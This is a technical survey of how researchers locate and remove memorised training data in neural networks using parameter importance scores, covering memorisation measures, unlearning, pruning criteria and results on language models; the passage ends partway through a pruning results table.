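# Locating memorised training data in neural networks with parameter importance scores

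## Memorised data and the search for where it is stored

A neural network trained on a large body of data learns general patterns, but it also memorises some individual items, such as the wrong label on a photograph, a page of a novel or somebody's phone number. In several lines of work, researchers try to find the part of a network that holds a memorised item, mostly so that they can remove it without retraining the network. Many of their methods use parameter importance scores, which estimate, with little computation, how much each parameter, or numerical setting, in the network matters.

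A network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A large language model has billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and training lowers it step by step. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. An example therefore leaves its trace as a long series of small changes, spread over many weights and mixed with the changes from all the other examples, and training keeps no record of which weights store what.

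### Three measures of memorisation

In the broadest sense, a model has memorised an example if its output on that example depends on whether the example was in the training data. Researchers measure this in three ways, and the results do not always agree.

For classifiers, which assign a label to an input, the standard definition comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Take a training algorithm *A*, a dataset *S*, and the example numbered *i* in it, with input *x<sub>i</sub>* and label *y<sub>i</sub>*. The memorisation score is

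$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where *h* is a trained model and *S* with the superscript is the dataset without example *i*. The probabilities are there because training involves chance, such as random starting weights. Suppose a photograph of a dog carries the label "cat". Of 100 models trained with the photograph, 98 answer "cat"; of 100 trained without it, 3 do. The score is 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95. An ordinary, correctly labelled dog might get 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because the other dogs in the data teach the model all it needs. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score passes some fixed constant such as 0.5.

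Computing reasonably precise scores directly for a dataset of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Each example was then left out of about 30% of the models, so the same set of models could be used to score every example. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that about 32% of its training examples scored 0.3 or more. Many of these were mislabelled or odd, but removing them from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. Feldman's explanation is that natural data has a long tail of rare cases. A model trained on only one example of a rare kind must memorise it to do well on the next one, and it cannot distinguish that example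 from an error.

Memorisation in this sense differs from overfitting, in which a model's performance on new data gets worse as training goes on. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the subject, distinguish the two partly because memorisation usually begins earlier. They also warn that many easily computed substitutes for the score, such as the size of an example's gradient, do not estimate it directly. The definition applies to text with little change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, describe a version that replaces "correct label" with a measure such as accuracy in predicting the next word.

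With language models, though, most people take memorisation to mean that the model can reproduce a passage word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, cut books into overlapping windows of 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They gave a model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the probabilities of the 50 tokens multiply, so a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average to reach it. Across 14 models and 200 books, most models had not memorised most books, either in whole or in part. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few titles, and it generated nearly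 all of the first Harry Potter novel when given only the opening words.

Failure to extract a passage does not prove that it is absent. Cooper and colleagues use "memorisation" for data that can be reconstructed from the model by any means, and they treat extraction as one kind of evidence for it. Exact matching can also miss passages that a model reproduces with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), one passage had a probability of zero of appearing word for word but 0.863 of appearing with at most five small edits. Extraction tests can also wrongly suggest memorisation, because a model may complete a predictable passage correctly without having been trained on it. Feldman's score guards against this by comparing models trained with and without the example, which a plain extraction test does not do.

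The remaining measure is detectability. A membership inference attack guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. Strong versions use reference models, which the attacker trains on different random subsets of similar data. The attacker compares the target model's loss on the example with the losses of reference models that were trained on it and of those that were not. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test such an attack on language models of up to a billion weights. They report success as AUC, a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under typical training conditions, the attack did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7. Repetition made the attack more successful. For one small model,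 training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how detectable an example was and how easily they could extract it. Any claim to have located "the memorised data" therefore applies to the examples that one measure picked out, and another measure might have picked out different ones.

### Removing an example after training

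Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if some of its training data had never been used. The examples to remove are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The obvious way to do this is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers judge methods that need less computation against this retrained model. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition in which unlearning succeeds if the altered model and the retrained model have the same distribution of outputs on the forget set.

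The goal is for the altered model to match the retrained one. A retrained image classifier will still label most ordinary dogs correctly, including dogs in the forget set, so an altered model that gets all of them wrong has been changed too much. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues use membership inference as a second check. They measure the share of forget-set examples that the attacker classifies as unseen and compare it with the share for the retrained model. An example with a memorisation score near zero needs hardly any unlearning by these standards, because training on it barely changed the model's answer.

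Retraining a large language model is too expensive for routine use, so work on language models often uses a looser goal. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) require that the model's answers to forget-set prompts differ substantially from the originals, that this change extend to paraphrased prompts, that answers on the retain set stay much the same, and that the procedure cost less than retraining. They note that judging by outputs alone is inadequate because a model may stop producing a phone number that is still recoverable from its weights, and later attacks or a little further training can bring it back.

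Localised unlearning tries to make a model forget certain training examples, called the forget set, by changing only a few of its weights. A localisation method uses the model and the forget set to produce a mask, which is a list of the weights to delete, reset or update. An unlearning algorithm then changes those weights and leaves the others fixed. The hope is that changing fewer weights does less damage to the model's other abilities. To test whether the localisation method makes a difference, researchers usually compare its mask with a random mask containing the same number of weights.

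### Why the location matters

Privacy is the most common motive for locating memorised data. Training data from the web contains names, addresses and phone numbers, and European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, planted biographies and other texts in the training data of language models to study what makes models memorise them. They found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. A password that occurs once in a small corpus is memorised more strongly than the same password in a large one. They also list a scientific motive, which is that a model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark will score higher on it than its abilities merit.

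Other reasons concern the quality of the model. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues mention data found after training to be outdated, mislabelled or poisoned (planted to corrupt the model's behaviour).

Where models store memorised data has become an issue in copyright cases. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, the German collecting society for music authors. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights are a reproduction in the legal sense, even if they exist there only as probability values. OpenAI had argued that GEMA must identify the specific parts of the text stored in the model. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* recounts that the judges rejected this argument because it was enough that simple prompts produced recognisable lyrics. Deutschlandfunk's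 *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI has appealed and maintains that its models store no retrievable copies of their training data. At the end of July 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, described the judgment as strengthening copyright against AI music firms. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) noted that the court again treated memorisation in the model as copying, contrary to an earlier British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

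A rights holder can therefore win in Munich without identifying which weights store the work. Location matters more when a court chooses a remedy. Cooper and colleagues observe that American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and that a model containing a memorised book might count as one. A reliable way to remove one book from the weights would allow a far narrower remedy than destroying the model.

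### Storage, deletion and update

"Where is it stored?" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from running them together.

In one sense, locating a memorised example means finding the weights that carry the information about it. For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows which weights these are. Boglioni and colleagues point out that the output of a localisation method can't be treated as the correct answer, since testing another method against it would only show whether the two methods agree. Researchers can instead create a known answer by planting the data themselves. In one of the two benchmarks proposed in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia write a new piece of information into a small, chosen set of weights and then check whether a method can find those weights.

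Without planting, the evidence on storage is indirect, and much of it concerns layers. Feldman and Zhang found evidence against the common belief that the last few layers do the memorising. To save time, they tried retraining only the last layer on each subset of the data, but this failed completely to detect memorised examples, which suggests that the earlier layers, trained once on everything, already held them. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, used deliberately mislabelled images, which a network can only get "right" by memorising them. They reset one layer at a time and retrained it on correctly labelled images alone. For most layers, including the last ones, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so none of these layers was necessary on its own. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024)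 reports that researchers still disagree about which layers memorise, and suggests that differing set-ups and definitions of memorisation may be the reason.

One can also look for weights whose deletion stops the model from recalling the example. Maini and colleagues did this with neurons, the units within a layer, each of which has its own group of weights. They removed the neurons most important to one example, one at a time, until the model's prediction changed. Removing about five was often enough, and mislabelled examples required only about a third as many removals as correctly labelled ones. These neurons were spread over many layers. Chang and colleagues' other benchmark similarly switches off the neurons that a method has identified and measures how much the model's recall of a memorised passage declines. Success in these tests does not prove that the deleted neurons stored the information,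 because they may only have passed it along.

Knowing where a fact seems to be stored may not help in choosing which weights to update to change it while preserving the model's other behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact with causal tracing, which garbles the input and then restores the network's internal signals piece by piece to see which piece brings back the right answer. Then they overwrote the fact at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits in the early and middle layers worked even for facts that seemed to be stored elsewhere.

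To rule out tracing errors as the cause of that result, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, planted the data themselves. They still found that updating the known storage region worked no better than updating a random region of equal size. Boglioni and colleagues, who planted personal data in individual weights and also tested whether it could be recovered, found that targeting the right weights did help. The two teams planted the data differently and defined success differently, so their findings may conflict less than they appear to.

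Overlap between memories complicates all three questions. A weight can store part of a memorised passage but be a poor candidate for deletion because it also helps with grammar. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. For the same amount of forgetting, models with less entangled knowledge lost less of what they were meant to keep.

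### Two opposed rules for choosing weights

Importance scores offer a shortcut around this difficulty. Each score estimates how much the loss depends on a weight, using the weight's size, its gradient or the curvature of the loss (how sharply the loss rises when the weight changes). Researchers have derived two opposite rules from these scores.

One rule for finding memorised data is to look for weights that matter little to the model as a whole. General patterns help with many examples, so damaging the weights behind them should raise the average loss considerably. A single odd example contributes almost nothing to the average, so weights that serve only that example should have low importance scores. Deleting the low-scoring weights should therefore remove memorised data. The rule is somewhat related to Feldman's theory, which treats model compression as one way of limiting memorisation,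 with a loss of accuracy that can be greater for rare groups. It is also practical because it can be applied without knowing which examples to forget.

The opposing rule is to compute the importance score on the forget set itself and choose the weights with the highest values. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues describe two such methods for image classifiers: SalUn, which uses the gradients of the forget set, and SSD, which finds weights that are disproportionately important to it. *SIMU* (2025) lists similar methods for language models, including one that sums gradients over each neuron to estimate its part in remembering the forget set.

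The rules give different results in a hypothetical example where the forget set is one example in a thousand. The table shows how much the loss rises when each of three weights is deleted.

| Weight | Rise in average loss, all data | Rise in loss, forget set | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | the low-importance rule |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | the forget-set rule |
| C | 0.003 | 2.0 | both |

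Weight A matters little for any of the data, and weight B is vital to the forget set because it is vital to all the data. Only C behaves like a dedicated store for the memorised examples. If networks stored most of their memorised data in weights like C, the two rules would produce much the same mask.

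## What gradients, curvature and weight size measure

The table above gives the rise in loss from deleting each of three weights. Measuring this rise exactly requires deleting the weight, running the model on the data and putting the weight back, so a model with billions of weights would need billions of runs. Importance scores estimate the rise, or one component of it, for all the weights at once. Most of these scores come from pruning, in which engineers delete weights to make a network smaller and faster. Others come from continual learning, which aims to teach a network new tasks without harming its performance on old ones. Researchers in both fields were looking for weights they could safely change, not for individual training examples, and they judged the result mainly by the network's average performance.

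### The cost of deleting a weight

Most of the scores are pieces of one formula, the Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value near a point from its slope and curvature at that point. Write *w* for the value of a weight, *g* for its gradient and *h* for its curvature. Moving the weight by a small amount *δ* changes the loss by about *gδ* + ½*hδ*². Deleting the weight means setting it to zero, so *δ* = −*w* and the change is

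$$\Delta L \approx -g\,w+\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,w^{2}$$

If several weights change at once, the full formula also has a term for each pair of weights, because changing one can alter the effect of changing another.

Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, turned this formula into a pruning method by making three simplifications. They dropped the terms for pairs of weights, since a network of only 2,600 weights already had a curvature table with about 6.5 million entries. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where every gradient is zero, so the term with *g* disappears. They also ignored everything in the expansion beyond the curvature term. What remains is the deletion cost

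$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,w^{2}$$

Deleting a weight increases the loss a lot if the weight is far from zero and the loss rises steeply as the weight moves. Computing the curvature *h* for every weight takes about as much work as computing the gradients.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten zip codes. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights did. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The predicted rise in loss matched the actual rise well until about 30% of the weights were gone. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before even after losing 60% of its weights. These figures are averages over the data, so the network's answers on a few unusual examples could have changed completely without affecting them much.

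### Weight size, with and without the input

The simplest score is magnitude, |*w*|, the absolute value of the weight, which requires no data. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, point out that ranking weights by magnitude amounts to assuming that the loss has the same curvature in every direction. If the curvature *h* is the same for all weights, ½*hw*² depends only on *w*.

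That assumption is fragile because a weight's size depends partly on the units of its input. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates this with a two-input model with weights of 10 and 0.1. Magnitude pruning would delete the second weight. Recording the second input in kilometres instead of metres makes its values 1,000 times smaller, so its weight has to grow from 0.1 to 100 to give the same output. Magnitude pruning would then delete the first weight, although the model's predictions are the same.

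Inside a large language model, the inputs to a layer can differ in scale by a similar amount. A few of the internal signals are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply each weight by the size of the signal it receives. Their score, Wanda, is

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

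where *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight from input *j* to output *i*. The second factor is the square root of the summed squares of input *j* over a sample of text. Suppose an output is the sum of two terms, one with a weight of 1 and an input near 100, the other with a weight of 2 and an input near 1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight and changes the output by about 100. Wanda removes the second and changes it by about 2.

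Wanda's score is closely related to the deletion cost. Deleting a weight changes the layer's output on each token by the weight times its input, and the score is the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes. Sun and colleagues describe the method as Optimal Brain Damage applied to each neuron separately, with the neuron's own output in place of the model's loss. They compare weights only with others that feed the same output. When they deleted half the weights of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% if they chose the weights by Wanda's score, and to 46.9% if they chose them by magnitude.

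Wanda scores each weight only by its effect on its layer's output, so it can't show whether the weight makes the model's final answer better or worse. That requires a gradient, and *Wanda++* (2025) describes how later versions put gradients back into the score.

### Gradient size, weighted gradients and Fisher information

Another score is gradient size, |*g*|. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) explains that it estimates the effect of moving every weight by the same small amount. The paper uses a variant that needs no labels because it replaces the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the squared size of the model's output. Neither version accounts for a weight's distance from zero, so neither estimates the effect of deleting the weight.

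The weighted gradient, |*w*·*g*|, is the size of the first term in the expansion above. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) traces this family of scores back to Skeletonization, one of the earliest pruning algorithms. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) uses the squared version, (*g*·*w*)², to score groups of weights in image classifiers. On ImageNet, these scores had a correlation above 93% with a reliable estimate of the effect of removing each group.

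This success is puzzling at first, because Le Cun and colleagues discarded the term that the weighted gradient keeps. One explanation is that training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues make this point in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020). In their tests, pruning with the first-order score preserved the loss about as well as pruning with a score that also included curvature. Another explanation is that Molchanov and colleagues square the gradients of small batches of data before averaging them. Squares can't be negative, so the average stays above zero even where the plain gradients sum to zero.

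Averaged squared gradients are also the basis of the diagonal Fisher information, which entered this field through continual learning. A network that learns a new task tends to forget its old ones. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from DeepMind, reduces this by adding a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{\mathrm{old}})^2$$

The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *F<sub>i</sub>* is the Fisher information of weight *i* on the old data. Weights with a high value stay close to where they were, while the others are free to move. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the definition as

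$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The diagonal Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a label *y*, where *y* is drawn from the model's own probabilities for an input *x*. It equals the average curvature if the loss is the negative log-probability and the model's predictions match the data. Researchers use it in place of *h* because it needs only first derivatives. "Diagonal" means that it leaves out the terms for pairs of weights.

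Many researchers use a shortcut called the empirical Fisher, which takes only the label recorded in the data. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines the Fisher information this way. The shortcut matters most for examples that the model has fitted well. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the right one a probability of 0.99, and take gradients with respect to the log-odds, the number from which it computes that probability. The squared gradient is 0.01² = 0.0001 for the right label and 0.99², or about 0.98, for the wrong one. The full definition averages the two, weighted by the labels' probabilities, and gives 0.0099. The shortcut gives 0.0001, about a hundred times less. A memorised example that the model now gets right with confidence therefore contributes very little to the empirical Fisher.

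Van de Ven compared several ways of calculating the Fisher information for elastic weight consolidation, using an image classifier that learned five tasks in a row. Final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 69.5% without elastic weight consolidation. A crude estimate therefore gives most of the benefit when protecting old tasks, but finding one example among thousands is a more demanding use of the same numbers.

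### Why a small gradient is ambiguous

A weight can have a tiny gradient for at least three reasons other than being unimportant, and these reasons have different implications for memorised data.

The gradient on a memorised example can be close to zero in the weights that store it, because the model has typically fitted such an example closely. The gradient depends on how wrong the output is as well as on how strongly the output depends on the weight. Suppose a weight of 2 multiplies an input of 5, the target is 10 and the loss is half the squared error. The output is exactly right, so the gradient is zero, yet deleting the weight changes the output to 0 and raises the loss to 50. The curvature *h* does reflect this dependence. It is 5² = 25, and half the curvature times the squared weight is ½ × 25 × 2² = 50, which equals the increase in loss.

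*MoreauPruner* (2024) notes that earlier pruning methods neglected the gradient term for this reason, but that the term does not vanish when the pruning sample comes from outside the training data. *Importance Estimation with Random Gradient for Neural Network Pruning* (Sapkota and Bhattarai, 2023) instead rescales the gradients at the output so that all examples contribute similarly to the score. Using curvature only partly solves the problem in classifiers, because with the usual log-probability loss, curvature also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It falls from 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99 to about 0.0001 at 0.9999, even if deleting the weight would still reverse the answer.

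Gradients from different examples can also cancel. If one example has a gradient of +3 for a weight and another has −3, their average is zero, although both examples depend on the weight. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero for every weight. Squaring the gradients before averaging them prevents this cancellation and gives 9 in the example above. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a common pruning score that averages first. Molchanov and colleagues found that adding up *g*·*w* over a large group of weights before squaring gave a very low correlation with the group's true importance, because the expected gradients approach zero. According to van de Ven, popular software libraries for continual learning have a similar flaw because they add up the gradients in a batch before squaring them.

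Finally, the weight may do nothing. A ReLU unit, the most common kind of neuron in image classifiers, outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative on every example, all the weights into and out of the unit have a gradient of zero. The model doesn't use anything stored in these weights, so deleting them removes no memorised data.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) measured how sensitive the loss is to each earlier training example by taking the gradient with respect to the example instead of the weights. Only some real images of digits had a high value, while nearly all random examples did. This measure can help identify examples that a network has memorised, but it doesn't show which weights hold them.

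### The effect of rescaling a unit

Another weakness of gradient size is that it can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output ten times larger, but dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the increase, so the network computes exactly the same function. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) describes this symmetry for a broad class of networks.

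After the change, an incoming weight is ten times larger, so an adjustment of fixed size has a tenth of its former effect and the gradient falls to a tenth. For an outgoing weight, the gradient rises tenfold. In both cases *w*·*g* stays the same, and so does ½*hw*², because the curvature *h* and *w*² change by a factor of 100 in opposite directions.

| Score | What it estimates | Incoming weight after rescaling | Outgoing weight after rescaling |
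|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Deletion cost if all curvatures were equal | 10 times larger | 10 times smaller |
| Gradient size | Effect of a small, fixed nudge | 10 times smaller | 10 times larger |
| Weighted gradient | Effect of deletion, from the slope alone | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Diagonal Fisher | Curvature | 100 times smaller | 100 times larger |
| Deletion cost | Effect of deletion at a minimum of the loss | Unchanged | Unchanged |
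| Wanda | Change in the layer's output after deletion | 10 times larger | Unchanged |

The change doesn't affect Wanda's ranking, because all the weights into the unit grow by the same factor and Wanda compares them only with one another.

This argument also appears in earlier debates about why networks generalise. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used this kind of rescaling to show that the same function can have a loss with high or low curvature. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) extended the point to gradients, but noted that in practice nobody rescales a network halfway through training. That is a fair reply, since a trained network has only one set of weights. But training may not give every unit a comparable scale, and a ranking across units will partly reflect those scales. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that, for one score of this type, rescaling units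 separately can reorder the ranking arbitrarily. Selective synaptic dampening avoids the problem by comparing a weight's Fisher information on two sets of data, since rescaling changes both values by the same factor.

The weighted gradient has its own bias, which depends on layer size. Tanaka and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLU and similar units, the sum of *w*·*g* over the weights into a unit equals the sum over the weights out of it. In a simple network without bias terms, every layer therefore has the same total, so the average score per weight is lower in larger layers. Selecting the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network will take a disproportionate share from the largest layer, regardless of what those weights store.

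### Four weights and one memorised example

A small example shows what an average score can and can't detect. Suppose a network has four weights that don't interact, each equal to 2. It was trained on 100 inputs and has memorised one of them. Weight *a* helps with every input, and its curvature is 1 on each. Weight *b* helps only with the memorised input, where its curvature is 25. Weight *c* is unused. Weight *d* helps only with one other input, which requires a rare but general skill, and its curvature there is also 25.

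| Weight | Role | Average curvature | Average deletion cost | Deletion cost on the memorised example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Common pattern | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *b* | Memorised example | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50 |
| *c* | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *d* | Rare general skill | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Magnitude can't rank the four weights because they are all the same size. If the network fits every input exactly, gradient size and the weighted gradient are zero for all four. The average deletion cost is more useful because it scores *b* lower than *a*, as the low-importance rule predicts. But it gives *b* and *d* the same score and gives the empty weight *c* a lower one. Deleting only the lowest-scoring weight therefore removes *c*, and the network forgets nothing. Deleting the three lowest-scoring weights removes both the memorised example and the rare skill.

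On the memorised example alone, *b* has the highest deletion cost, but only because *a* matters little to that example. If *a* had a curvature of 30 on every input, its deletion cost would be 60 and it would rank above *b*, which is the problem that weight B posed in the earlier table. Isolating *b* requires comparing its deletion cost on the memorised example with its deletion cost on the other data, which is zero.

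Average curvature alone does not determine whether to update the weights with the highest or the lowest scores. In the abstract of *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025) recommend updating the weights with the largest curvature, but in the method section they recommend those with the smallest. For the second choice, they argue that training has left these weights in wide, flat valleys, where they are hardest to unlearn. In the example, *a* has the largest average curvature and *c* the smallest, so neither recommendation would put *b* first.

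### What the two rules assume

Both rules work only if some weights are used mostly for the memorised example, so the overlap between memories described earlier is a problem for both. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) expect most weights to have some Fisher information on the forget set.

Scoring weights one at a time also assumes that they interact little. For example, two weights of 2 and −2 might receive the same input of 5 and feed the same output, whose target is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, deleting either weight alone raises it by 50, but deleting both leaves it unchanged because their contributions cancel. Interactions can also make a weight with a low score important, and *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) gives this as a reason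 why small weights may matter.

Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions between weights in every problem they examined. In a network with nine weights trained on XOR (deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on), pruning by magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight that the network could not do without, even after retraining. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, accounts for the interactions. It scores a weight by *w*² divided by twice the matching diagonal entry of the inverse curvature matrix, and it adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. It found the right weight every time, but the full matrix would be far too large to compute for a network with billions of weights.

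The data used for scoring must also be representative, especially for the low-importance rule. Suppose someone scores the four weights on 10 of the 100 inputs, chosen at random. Nine times out of ten, the sample misses the memorised example and *b* scores zero, just like the unused *c*. Otherwise, *b* has an average curvature of 2.5 and deleting it would raise the loss by an estimated 5, so it ranks as the most important weight, above *a*. The forget-set rule avoids this problem for *b* because the forget set is known, but it still needs a good sample of the other data to protect weights like *d*.

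The Taylor formula is accurate only for small changes, and deleting a large weight is a large change. Laurent and colleagues found that pruning in many rounds, recomputing the scores each time, greatly reduced the damage to the loss. When they did all the pruning in one round using the Optimal Brain Damage score, with no limit on the size of the change, the loss diverged in all five runs. The formula is more accurate for an unlearning algorithm that makes only small changes to the selected weights, so a score that is a poor guide to deletion may still be useful for choosing which weights to update.

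## Pruning the weights and attention heads that matter least

The simplest test of the low-importance rule is to delete the parts of a network that matter least to its general performance and see whether it reproduces less of its training data. The result is hard to interpret because deletion also damages the network, and a damaged network reproduces less training data regardless of which weights it lost. A fair test therefore compares how much training data is reproduced by networks with equal general performance.

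### Why recall falls first

Researchers usually measure a language model's general performance by its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity is better.

Exact recall is much more fragile than perplexity. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each of the next 32 tokens of a memorised passage right, it recites all 32 about 97% of the time. If damage lowers the chance to 95% per token, it recites them only 19% of the time, even though 95% is still far higher than a model's accuracy on ordinary text.

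Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, measured this effect with quantisation, which saves memory by rounding weights to fewer bits and doesn't single out any of them as unimportant. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models with public training data and a published list of passages they have memorised. Sasi compared the losses with the ratio

$$s=\frac{\log m}{\log c}$$

where *m* is the share of recitations that survives and *c* is the original perplexity divided by the new one. A ratio above 1 means that recall falls faster than general performance. After rounding to four bits, a model with 1 billion weights still recited 72% of the passages it had recited before, while its perplexity rose only from 7.58 to 7.90, so the ratio was about 8. A model with 410 million weights kept 27% of its recitations and its perplexity rose from 8.88 to 15.35, for a ratio of 2.4. Since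 rounding involves no selection, a pruning method that reduces recall faster than general performance has not thereby found where the memorised data is.

### What pruned image classifiers get wrong

The idea that pruning removes unusual cases first comes from work on image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels, deleting the smallest weights during training. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But for about 10% of the test images, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks.

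Even unpruned networks classified only about 40% of these images correctly. In one study, 85 participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of such images, compared with 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. The pattern resembles Feldman's long tail of rare cases, but it isn't direct evidence about memorisation, because the images came from the test set and the networks had never trained on them.

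Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, gave some training images random wrong labels, then repeatedly deleted the network's smallest weights and retrained it. In one classifier, the average loss before pruning was 0.03 to 0.13 higher on the wrongly labelled images than on the rest, depending on how many labels were wrong. At the pruning level with the best validation accuracy, the gap was 1.38 to 2.97, so the network no longer closely fitted most of the wrong labels. Networks that were narrower from the start showed a similar effect without having any weights deleted, which suggests that the number of weights mattered.

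Light pruning instead slightly improved the fit to wrong labels. *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that moderate pruning with retraining can lower test accuracy without changing accuracy on the mislabelled training set. This happened whether the weights to prune were chosen by magnitude, by gradient or at random.

### Deleting small weights from language models

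In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) applied magnitude pruning to five Pythia models without retraining them. They prompted each model with the openings of 5,000 training sequences and counted how many it continued word for word. The table gives their results for the model with 6.9 billion weights, with 50-token prompts.

| Where they deleted the smallest weights | Recited, 30% pruning | Perplexity, 30% | Recited, 40% pruning | Perplexity, 40% |
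|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.9% | 8.23 | 1.7% | 8.23 |
| Equal share of every layer | 1.2% | 8.91 | 1.1% | 8.98 |
| Whole model, in one ranking | 1.0% | 8.98 | 0.9% | 9.06 |
| Attention layers only | 0.7% | 10.92 | 0.6% | 10.99 |
| First quarter of the layers | 0.8% | 9.13 | 0.6% | 9.56 |
| Last quarter of the layers | 0.7% | 8.97 | 0.8% | 9.03 |

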